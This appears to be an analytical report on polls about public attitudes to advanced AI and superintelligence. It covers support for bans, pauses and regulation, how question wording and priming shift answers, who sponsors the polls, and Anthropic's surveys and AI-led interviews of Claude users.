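| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5 | 24.0 | 49.5 |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9 | 24.9 | 46.2 |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6 | 30.6 | 33.8 |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7 | 29.6 | 43.8 |

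About half of respondents rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong, and about a quarter accepted it. Forty-four percent rejected the idea of a duty to use AI. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

For these statements, Eom and colleagues told respondents that AI meant the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, and gave examples such as self-driving cars, apps that recognize faces in photos, and services that recommend music. The statements were therefore not about superintelligence. A person can see nothing wrong with music recommendations and still oppose building a system that could outmanoeuvre governments.

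The surveys also asked for different kinds of judgement. Bryson Gillette asked under what conditions development should go ahead, while the Wisconsin statements concern whether creating AI is wrong in itself. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed until it is safe can consistently deny that creating AI is wrong.

Although 26.5 percent agreed with the Wisconsin statement that it is wrong to create AI at all, only 17 percent told Bryson Gillette that expert-level AI should never be developed. Anyone who holds the first view should presumably hold the second. The form of the questions could explain the gap. Some people agree with almost any statement they are shown, and about half of those who agreed with the Wisconsin statement chose only "somewhat agree". Without them, the figure drops to 13.4 percent. Bryson Gillette's question let people with mild objections choose to wait for proof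 of safety.

The Wisconsin survey also found people holding hopes and fears together. Asked about using AI in science and technology, 65.9 percent agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59.4 percent agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. At least a quarter of respondents must have agreed with both. And although 48.6 percent thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, 61.2 percent supported research involving AI. (These are all overall results. The survey's breakdowns of support for research by party, age and education mistakenly repeat the figures for federal funding.)

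### Support for bans

In 2023, 63 percent of Americans surveyed by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to digital minds, supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute ran its survey later, but believed it was the first large public survey to focus on this kind of advanced AI.

The institute is mainly interested in sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. Sentience is separate from superintelligence, since a system could outperform people at every mental task and feel nothing. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58 percent in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023. By late 2024 it had reached 66 percent. These figures, from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, exclude everyone who answered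 "no opinion", so they are higher than shares of all respondents would be. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends in the survey. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025.

For the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues also put the questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Support for the ban on sentient AI was 57 percent in this group, 9 points lower than in the main sample. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific users had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent of the main sample. They also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. This fits the worry that online volunteers are unusually comfortable with technology. If the same is true of the panel in Bryson Gillette's survey, that survey may have understated the public's doubts about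 superintelligence.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) found much less support for a ban on sentient AI. They surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 and defined subjective experience for them as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions, pleasure and pain. Only 31 percent agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. Leaving out those who took neither side raises support to just 43 percent (31 ÷ 72), so the way the AIMS survey treats "no opinion" can't account for the difference. The definition may have made the idea less alarming, or respondents may have preferred milder measures, since 66 percent wanted immediate regulation. Either way, majorities for banning a kind of AI that few people have thought about seem fragile.

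Newer polls have asked directly about superintelligence, but without the option of waiting until it is safe. In late September 2026, the firm behind the Future of Life Institute's survey interviewed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it, nearly twice the 30 percent who said "never" a year earlier. The simpler explanation for the difference is that, with no conditional answer available, many people who want to wait for proof of safety probably said they opposed building it now, though opinion may also have hardened.

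The same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Some supporters may have cared mainly about the pause. The ban also applies to AI that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, so someone who would accept a superintelligence that people could control has no reason to object to it.

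## How the question changes the answer

Polls that ask about one proposal at a time leave respondents to imagine the alternative. A person asked about banning more powerful AI may compare the ban with strict regulation or with no rules, and could give a different answer in each case. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) instead asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels to choose between two policies at a time.

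### One ban, two rivals

AIPI described three policies. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under the ban, it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved they would be safe. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models. These would include guardrails to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and to stop AI from evading human control.

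| Choice offered | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |

Most voters chose mandatory standards over the temporary ban, and most chose the ban over no regulation. Most also chose standards over no regulation, so the majority preferences give a consistent ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. If most had chosen no regulation over standards, the preferences would have been circular and given no such ranking.

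A supporter of the ban could accurately write the headline "Voters back ban on more powerful AI by more than three to one", and an opponent could just as accurately write "Voters reject ban on more powerful AI by three to one".

The second headline is a better guide to what these voters wanted most. The same people probably answered all three questions, since AIPI gives separate sample sizes only for questions it put to some of the respondents, and gives none for these. If so, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards (63 − 21 = 42 percent of the sample). Among Democrats, 73 percent preferred the ban to no regulation, but only 26 percent preferred it to standards. Among Republicans, the figures were 56 and 18 percent.

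AIPI concludes that voters chose the ban mostly to avoid having no rules. That fits the figures, but the wording also favored the standards option. That option's description required guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, but left out the possibility that developers might be unable to build them. A voter who believed the description would expect safety without any delay, and so would have little reason to pick the ban. Pollsters could make the comparison fairer by telling people that the standards might fail and that the ban would postpone medical advances.

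Standards were also the moderate option, and people with little other information may choose a compromise. A moderate option was also popular in a 2024 AIPI poll. TIME quotes a comment on the poll, which described development with guardrails as "the one that people overwhelmingly want".

People seem to answer much the same way when a pollster names no alternative as when the alternative is no regulation. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16 percent opposed it. That is close to AIPI's 63 to 17 for the ban over no regulation, even though Verasight asked about a "pause" rather than a "ban". But Verasight's question treated the pause as a step towards regulation, while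 AIPI made people choose between the two.

### Data centres

AIPI asked parallel questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. When voters had to choose between allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific rules and not allowing new ones, 57 percent chose not to allow them and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the first option included rules for the AI systems inside the centres and the wording of the ban stayed the same, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose to allow them.

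Support for the data-centre ban fell by 19 points, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI. One likely reason is that the rules offered as an alternative covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not noise, water or electricity prices, so someone who objected to a data centre itself had no reason to switch.

The nine-point lead for regulated data centres is also only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is nearly 8 points. That margin is larger than the survey's published 4.2 points because a lead depends on two shares, both of which could be off. Democrats split evenly, at 44 percent each, while Republicans chose the regulated data centre by 54 percent to 29.

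The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* is misleading when it says that majorities in both parties, 72 and 77 percent, "would accept" a local data centre built with guardrails. Those figures come from a third question, in which the only other option was a data centre without AI rules. People who wanted no data centre could only say they weren't sure or pick the version they disliked less. When respondents could choose no data centre, the share of Democrats choosing the regulated one was 28 points lower.

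### Agreeing with a statement

The highest figures in AIPI's survey come from agree/disagree questions. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. No more than 8 percent disagreed with any of the three.

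Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever the pollster reads out, probably raised these figures. Pollsters can detect it by also asking whether people agree with the opposite statement. Suppose 60 percent of people favour a rule, 30 percent oppose it and 10 percent agree with anything. Then 70 percent will agree that the government should adopt the rule, and 40 percent will agree that it shouldn't. Both figures are 10 points too high, but the 30-point gap between them is correct.

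AIPI didn't include opposite statements. The Sentience Institute's survey on digital minds did, asking people both whether they supported regulation that slows AI down and whether they opposed it. But *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) explains that the researchers did not vary the wording systematically because that would have made the survey too long.

Reversed statements remove the bias towards agreeing only if there are enough of them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI on a scale from 1 to 7, by averaging answers to two statements in favour and one against. The researchers flip the answer to the opposing statement, so that a 6 becomes a 2. Someone who answers 6 to everything therefore scores 4.7 (6 + 6 + 2, divided by 3), above the neutral score of 4. The same person would score 6 on the study's measure of support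 for bans, because all three of its statements begin "I support".

Acquiescence alone can't explain the majority in favour of an off switch. Support would fall from 86 percent to half only if 36 percent of the sample had agreed out of habit. A bigger weakness is that none of AIPI's three statements mentions a drawback. Few people would object to an off switch if they hadn't heard that it might be expensive, slow development or prove impossible to guarantee.

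AIPI's results also seem contradictory. Eighty-two percent said companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they could control it, yet only 21 percent preferred a temporary ban to standards, and 66 percent preferred standards. At least 48 percent must have supported holding off but chosen standards over the ban (82 + 66 − 100). Holding off and the ban would both stop companies from building superintelligence until they had met a safety condition, though the ban would also cover any system more powerful than today's, even one less intelligent than a person. Many people seem to like the condition more than the word "ban", or to think that standards would achieve the same thing.

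Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute considered each approach to AI development separately, which made it easy to support several. Some backed approaches that can't coexist. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support of any approach. At least 52 percent must therefore have supported heavy regulation, so at least 4 percent supported both. If their support for heavy regulation matched the 73 percent among adults in general, at least 25 percent supported both. Among people who scored low on the AI quiz, 39 percent supported unrestricted development, although the group's two favourite approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause.

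Fewer people support checking AI models before release when they hear an argument against it or have to choose between approaches. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, asked 2,000 adults the simplest question, whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. The other questions in the table are from AIPI.

| Proposal | Form of the question | For (%) | Against, or for the alternative (%) |
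|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove safety before release | Yes or no, no arguments given | 76 | 12 |
| Companies must run safety tests before release | Support or oppose, with an argument for each side | 71 | 13 |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Choice against light-touch oversight | 68 | 20 |
| Required government review | Choice against voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
| Government testing for national-security risks | Support or oppose, with an argument for each side | 59 | 23 |

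The proposals also differ, so the 17-point range reflects both wording and real preferences. Some people may trust companies to run tests but not want the government to run them. Still, a majority supports every version, even when voters have just read that the policy could slow American AI development.

### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 that people sometimes answer survey questions without having a settled opinion. He compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one interview to another.

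On a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers from 1956 predicted their answers from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had simply been changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and that the rest were answering more or less at random. He called the random answers nonattitudes.

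The share of people without a real opinion may be larger than the share who change their answer between interviews. Suppose a question has two possible answers, people with real opinions never change them, and everyone else picks at random each time. Half of those picking at random will give the same answer twice by chance. So if 30 percent of the sample switch answers between two interviews, 60 percent must be answering at random.

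Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, objected in 1975 that vague questions can produce unstable answers from people whose views are stable. Both problems could affect polls on superintelligence, because few people have had to think about it and pollsters describe it in different ways. Converse's test would require asking the same people the same question about superintelligence several times over a few years.

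Until someone does that, the "not sure" answers offer a rough guide. About 10 percent of voters were unsure about AIPI's agree/disagree statements. The share was 13 to 19 percent on the choices between a ban, standards and no regulation, and 22 percent on the choice between unregulated data centres and none. The same people found it harder to answer when they had to compare two policies. Some of those who readily agreed that AI needs an off switch may have had no opinion about how the government should regulate it.

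How pollsters describe AI also affects the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 48 percent did. Monmouth's description may have brought hostile robots to mind. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, which made it easier to lean slightly one way. Only 19 percent of its respondents were neutral, compared with 46 percent of Monmouth's. Opinions can't be very firm if a different description and a few extra answer options can move the result by 39 points.

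People respond more favourably to questions about AI products than to questions about AI development. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America; 39 percent said good and 39 percent said bad. In a Pew survey the month before, people who thought AI was advancing too quickly outnumbered those who thought it was advancing too slowly by about 30 to one.

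### What people read before they answer

Priming happens when something people have just read or heard affects how they answer the next question. AIPI's questionnaire could easily have primed voters. If they saw the questions in the published order, they had twice read about the risk of cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before choosing between a ban, standards and no regulation. They had also just considered the statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI. This would tend to make "no regulation" less attractive, though it is harder to say whether it would favour the ban or the standards.

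The priming doesn't seem to have made voters much more worried overall. After reading most of these questions, 56 percent said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 percent of adults in a Pew survey the same month. Researchers can limit priming by varying the order of questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment run in several countries, asks about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in a random order.

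The best way to measure how information changes people's answers is to give it to a random half of the sample. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, did something similar with four groups, using a sample of 1,985 Americans. One group read about how campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for example with faked videos. Two groups read about more ordinary uses, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers then asked whether "powerful AI systems should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Support was 29 percent among people who had read nothing and 38 percent among those who had read about deception.

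With just under 500 people in each group, the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. The text was about election campaigns, yet it made people more willing to stop AI altogether. Jungherr and colleagues ran a second experiment with separate samples of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party the text accused. Among people who read no text, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats favoured a halt, whereas AIPI found the opposite pattern two years later. The samples were not meant to represent each party, so the gap is unreliable.

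Reading about one danger of AI doesn't seem to make people less concerned about others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, while others covered its current harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe worried more about it, but no less about immediate harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

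The style of a text appears to matter less than what it reports. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people several pages about AI in one of two versions. One described AI in human terms, for example by discussing how models "think", and the other described the same facts in terms of "mechanisms". The wording made little or no difference to people's views on almost everything the researchers measured.

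After reading articles about severe dangers from AI, a further 97 people saw its effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, finding that the data fitted a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in confidence in testing 37 times better. These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about the risk of humans losing control of AI, a main theme of such warnings.

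The researchers compared the 97 people only with their own earlier answers, so some may have guessed what the study was about and answered to match. Nobody knows how long the change lasted. Both this experiment and Jungherr's recruited people through Prolific, whose users may react differently from other Americans to a text about AI.

Telling people about both sides of the argument may reduce support for a pause. In April 2023, soon after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for one, YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favour, depending on the wording. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" had signed and that other technology leaders disagreed, and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent opposed. It thinks its more neutral wording may explain the difference. But it also recruited through Prolific,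 where a ban on sentient AI got 9 points less support than in a more representative sample, so the source of the sample could account for the whole gap.

Hearing opposing arguments doesn't necessarily change people's conclusions. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 adults on the issues before asking them about regulation. The briefing explained that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others find those fears exaggerated. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI in the United States and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

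In these studies, information and arguments usually changed support for a halt by less than 10 points. In AIPI's survey, changing the alternative offered to a ban changed support for the ban by 42 points.

### Wanting something and putting it first

People who say AI is moving too fast may not support slowing it down. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans what should happen to ensure that AI benefits humanity, and let them choose three actions from a list. Twenty-seven percent chose slowing AI development for safety, while 47 percent chose making AI companies legally liable for harm, 44 percent putting safety before growth, and 29 percent independent watchdogs with real power.

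The share of people who want AI to slow down may be higher than the 27 percent who chose that option, because respondents could make only three choices. Someone might want slower development but think liability is more urgent. "Safety before growth" may also have drawn people who would otherwise have chosen slowing down, since it sounds like a broader version of the same idea. Between 44 and 71 percent chose at least one of the two, depending on how many chose both. Anthropic's survey also included 16- and 17-year-olds and took place a few months before most of the polls on pace.

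The comparison suggests that far fewer people make slowing down their top priority than the 60 to 70 percent who say "too fast". Rethink Priorities found a similar gap in 2023. Half of Americans supported a pause, but 72 percent said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life.

People also mention some dangers much less often when the question doesn't name them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on open-ended interviews with 80,508 Claude users around the world in December 2025. When asked how AI could develop in ways that went against their values, 6.7 percent mentioned existential risk, which included uncontrollable AI and human extinction. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race.

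Much of that difference could come from who was answering. The interviewees were active Claude users, who had found AI useful enough to keep using it, and most lived outside the United States. The interviewer, a version of Claude, first asked them what they hoped AI would do for them, which may have steered them towards personal concerns. They raised 2.3 worries each on average, so many probably had others they didn't mention.

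Concern about jobs also varied with how people were asked, but less than fear of extinction did. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, where people picked from a list, 64 percent were worried about job losses. In the interviews, 22 percent brought up jobs or the economy. Worry about work was therefore about three times as common when people saw it on a list, while fear of extinction was about five and a half times as common in the poll that asked about it directly. Many people seem to take extinction seriously when asked about it but don't often think of it themselves.

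### Who pays for the poll

Groups that want a particular policy pay for much of the polling on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) works for regulation and has combined polling with advocacy from the start. The full title of its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) says the group launched to "Advocate for Responsible AI Policies". AI Impacts, a research group, calls AIPI "a pro-caution advocacy organization". Anthropic sells AI and has its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety testing. News organisations generally have less at stake in the policy but have an interest in striking results.

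Each sponsor emphasised findings that suited it. The Future of Life Institute put "Regulation (or Prohibition)" in the title of its report, AIPI stressed that voters prefer standards to a ban, and Anthropic linked its policy proposals to the public's wish for accountability. But all three also published less convenient results. Majorities in the Future of Life Institute's survey saw good reasons to build superhuman AI. AIPI reported that 63 percent chose a ban over no regulation. Anthropic found that only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, a lower share than for any other institution it asked about.

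Sponsors have more influence through the questions they choose than through how they collect answers. In 2023 AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word, and reports that the results were close. That is reassuring about AIPI's panel, but any slant in the questions would have appeared in both surveys. AIPI's first poll, which YouGov conducted, found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down. Five months later, Verasight found that 47 percent of adults did, in a poll that let people favour neither slowing down nor speeding up.

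| Sponsor | Question | More cautious answer (%) | Less cautious answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | How to develop superhuman AI | 64 (never, or only once safe) | 5 (as quickly as possible) |
| AIPI, 2026 | Standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Should government be involved in developing and regulating AI? | 71 (yes) | – |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | Pace of development | 64 (too fast) | 8 (too slow) |
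| Fox News, 2025 | Careful or rapid development | 80 | 20 |

Few Americans choose faster development or an absence of rules, whoever sponsors the poll. At most about a quarter did so, even in polls that offered only two options and described this one as bringing earlier breakthroughs or an advantage over China. Majorities also supported government regulation of AI in every poll that asked about it directly. The lowest figure was 55 percent, in Monmouth's January 2023 poll about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Most people also want proof of safety or control before anyone builds superintelligence, whether they chose from several positions, as in the Future of Life Institute's survey, or agreed or disagreed with a statement, as in AIPI's.

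Support for stopping development varies much more. It was 67 percent when Verasight asked about a temporary pause without mentioning an alternative, and 51 percent when Rethink Priorities told respondents that technology leaders disagreed about a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30 percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI never to be built when they could instead choose to require proof of safety first. Only 21 percent of the voters AIPI surveyed chose a temporary ban when they could choose mandatory standards instead.

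## The reasons people give for their doubts

Job loss is the most common reason Americans give for worrying about AI. In the Public Record, Anthropic's late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 percent worried about job losses. Fifty-six percent worried that relying on AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, and 52 percent worried about misinformation.

Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged the ones that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, so the 64 percent includes people who were only "somewhat worried". Even by that low standard, only three of the 20 harms worried a majority of respondents, although every harm worried at least a quarter of them.

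Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI "going rogue" did. An AI that obeyed its owners could still help a criminal or put somebody out of work. Pollsters often ask whether to delay superintelligence until someone has shown that it is safe and controllable, but proof that it can be controlled would not address the most common worries. Some people who want development to slow down may be thinking about their pay rather than machines escaping human control.

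The published margin of error is only 0.6 points, but it leaves out any bias from YouGov's use of its opt-in panel.

### Worrying about other people

In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common worry among both Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (62 percent). People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about it than people with a high school education or less. Anthropic points out that better-educated people's work already overlaps more with what AI does.

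Most workers seem to expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs rather than their own. The Quinnipiac University Poll for March 2026, a random telephone survey of 1,397 adults, found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. These views are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, for example, most workers would still be right to expect to keep theirs.

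Both figures had risen since April 2025, when they were 56 and 21 percent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a higher level of personal worry, at 41 percent of employed people surveyed in February and March 2026. However, its question covered having their hours cut as well as losing their job.

Young adults were the most pessimistic about the job market. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent of those born in 1997 or later expected fewer jobs, compared with 57 percent of those born before 1946. Many young adults are looking for their first job, so a shortage of openings would affect them before people who already have jobs.

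The fear of losing the ability to think also seems to be partly about other people. In Anthropic's survey, about one in five of those who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about one in three of those who didn't worry about it. Teachers and others in education were more worried than people in any other occupation except arts and design, presumably because of what they see their students doing.

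### Medicine as the main hope

Anthropic asked about hopes differently, asking people to choose their top three from a list of 17. Forty-eight percent chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36 percent chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and making life easier came next, with 23 percent each. Curing disease was far above the 18 percent or so (3 ÷ 17) that each hope would have got if people had spread their choices evenly. People could choose as many fears as they liked but only three hopes, so the results don't show that more people fear for jobs than hope for cures.

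Annenberg's survey, which used a probability sample, asked Americans what effect they expected AI to have on the country over the next ten years. Seventeen percent expected a positive effect, 42 percent a negative effect, and 32 percent equal amounts of both. Of the seven areas covered, people were most optimistic about medical research, where 57 percent expected a positive effect. No more than 24 percent expected one in any other area, including 19 percent for the economy and 5 percent for relations with China.

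Quinnipiac found a more even split on health care, where 43 percent expected AI to do more good than harm and 45 percent expected the opposite. Annenberg asked about research and discoveries, while "health care" also covers a visit to the doctor, and people can welcome a drug that AI discovered but still not want AI to treat them.

Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent would want both AI and a human to read theirs, 14 percent would want only a human, and 3 percent would want only the AI. A computer science professor quoted by the pollster took this as a sign of distrust. Wanting both may also be sensible, because an AI that is more accurate than a human might not be more accurate than the two working together.

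Distrust, or at least a wish to keep people in charge, better explains why 80 percent said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them, assigning their tasks and schedules.

### Who people trust to decide

In Anthropic's survey, Americans trusted AI companies less than any other institution to make decisions about AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports similar results from French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses in the region in 2025, and 734 people answered. The table gives the share who trusted each institution, which for Switzerland means "high" or "very high" trust.

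| Institution | United States (%) | French-speaking Switzerland (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts (US); universities and research institutes (Switzerland) | 43 | 57 |
| Federal government (US); public authorities (Switzerland) | 20 | 42 |
| International bodies | 20 | 27 |
| State and local government | 19 | – |
| AI companies (US); technology companies (Switzerland) | 15 | 10 |
| Social media companies | – | 2 |

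The Swiss trusted their authorities much more, but in both places experts came first and AI companies came below every public body. The comparison is rough, partly because Anthropic asked about trusting these groups to make decisions about how companies develop and use AI, while EPFL asked about trusting them to develop and use it responsibly. Also, only about 10 percent of the people who received EPFL's questionnaire filled it in, and they may think better of universities than those who didn't.

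No institution on the American list had the trust of a majority, so whichever one decided to build or forbid superintelligence would start without most people's trust.

Seventy-one percent of Americans told Anthropic that the government should have a role in developing and regulating AI, but only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make the decisions. So at least 51 percent (71 − 20) wanted the government to have a role but didn't trust it with those decisions. They may want a check on the companies, even an unreliable one, or they may want the government to enforce rules that experts have written. When Anthropic asked about eight specific areas, majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy (56 percent) and child safety (52 percent).

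Pessimism about AI only partly explains the wish for regulation, because some enthusiasts want more rules too. In Annenberg's survey, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI to be equally good and bad for the country, 57 percent said so, as did 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. The last group had fewer than 100 people, so its figure could be off by about 13 points.

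### In people's own words

Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users let people describe their worries in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Over one week, it invited everyone with a Claude website account to talk with an AI interviewer. The interviewer asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Everyone got the same main questions, and Claude adapted the follow-up questions to their answers. People from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

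No team could read that many conversations in a reasonable time, so Anthropic used Claude for the analysis too. Claude-based classifiers sorted each conversation into categories, recording one main hope for each person and every concern the person raised.

Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7 percent. This covers made-up facts and sources, and the work of checking for them. Jobs and the economy came second at 22.3 percent, followed by autonomy and agency at 21.9 percent, the decline of people's own thinking at 16.3 percent, and governance at 14.7 percent. About 11 percent had no concerns.

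Two of these categories relate to consent. "Autonomy and agency" includes AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and AI being forced on people who don't want it. "Governance" includes missing laws, unclear liability, and too little democratic oversight. Since one person could raise both, between 22 and 37 percent of interviewees raised at least one. Both categories are broad, however. The first would include both an office worker whose boss insists on a chatbot and someone who fears that humanity will lose control. Only 3 percent of interviewees mentioned democracy and political integrity.

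Some of the published remarks show how varied these worries are. A marketer in Australia asked, "How do you develop something responsibly when you have yet to understand its capabilities?" A student in Japan said "it feels like Claude is drawing the line", and that even this answer didn't feel like their own opinion. Someone in the United Kingdom, thinking of weapons, said, "Right now a human has to sit and decide to harm someone else." Voters could in principle tell AI developers to wait until they understood what they were building, as the marketer seems to want. But a vote would do little for the student, whose complaint is about making up their own mind.

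Concerns varied between regions. Governance came up more often in Oceania (19 percent) and North America (18 percent) than in East Asia (12 percent). Surveillance and privacy worried 17 percent of people in Western Europe but only 7 percent in East Asia, where people were more likely to mention the decline of their own thinking (18 percent). In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18 percent had no concerns, about twice the share in North America. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead, and that AI may not yet have changed much of the work there.

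The interviewees were far from representative of the world, though. Nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, and fewer than 500 in Central Asia. They were also active users of Claude, and Anthropic rated 67 percent of them, and about 65 percent of those in North America, as positive about AI on balance. Annenberg's survey used a different question, but its figure of 17 percent is so much lower that the users must be more enthusiastic than Americans in general.

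Asking about hopes first may also have made people's answers more positive, and the company was using its own product to interview them about that product. People still complained, most often about unreliability, but someone who thinks the company shouldn't exist would be less likely to accept its invitation. The results are better evidence of what worries satisfied customers than of how many people worry.

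### Hope and alarm in the same person

Anthropic's main conclusion from the interviews is that people do not divide into hopeful and alarmed camps. It compared five benefits with five matching harms, pairing learning from AI, for example, with losing the ability to think without it. In every pair, people who raised the benefit were more likely than others to raise the harm.

The link was strongest for emotional support. Sixteen percent of interviewees talked about AI as a source of support, 12 percent talked about becoming emotionally dependent on it, and 22 percent raised at least one of the two, so about 6 percent must have raised both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two had been unrelated, only about 2 percent would have raised both (16 percent of 12 percent). The overlap was therefore three times what chance would produce, as Anthropic says. Still, most of those who valued the support (about 10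 of the 16 percent) said nothing about dependence.

Some of the overlap may come from people who talked more and so mentioned more of everything. Anthropic considers a similar objection, that the order of the questions produced the pattern. It replies that question order would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3 times what chance would produce. That is a reasonable answer for the differences between the pairs, but even the smallest overlap was well above chance, so talkative people could still have raised the overlap in all five.

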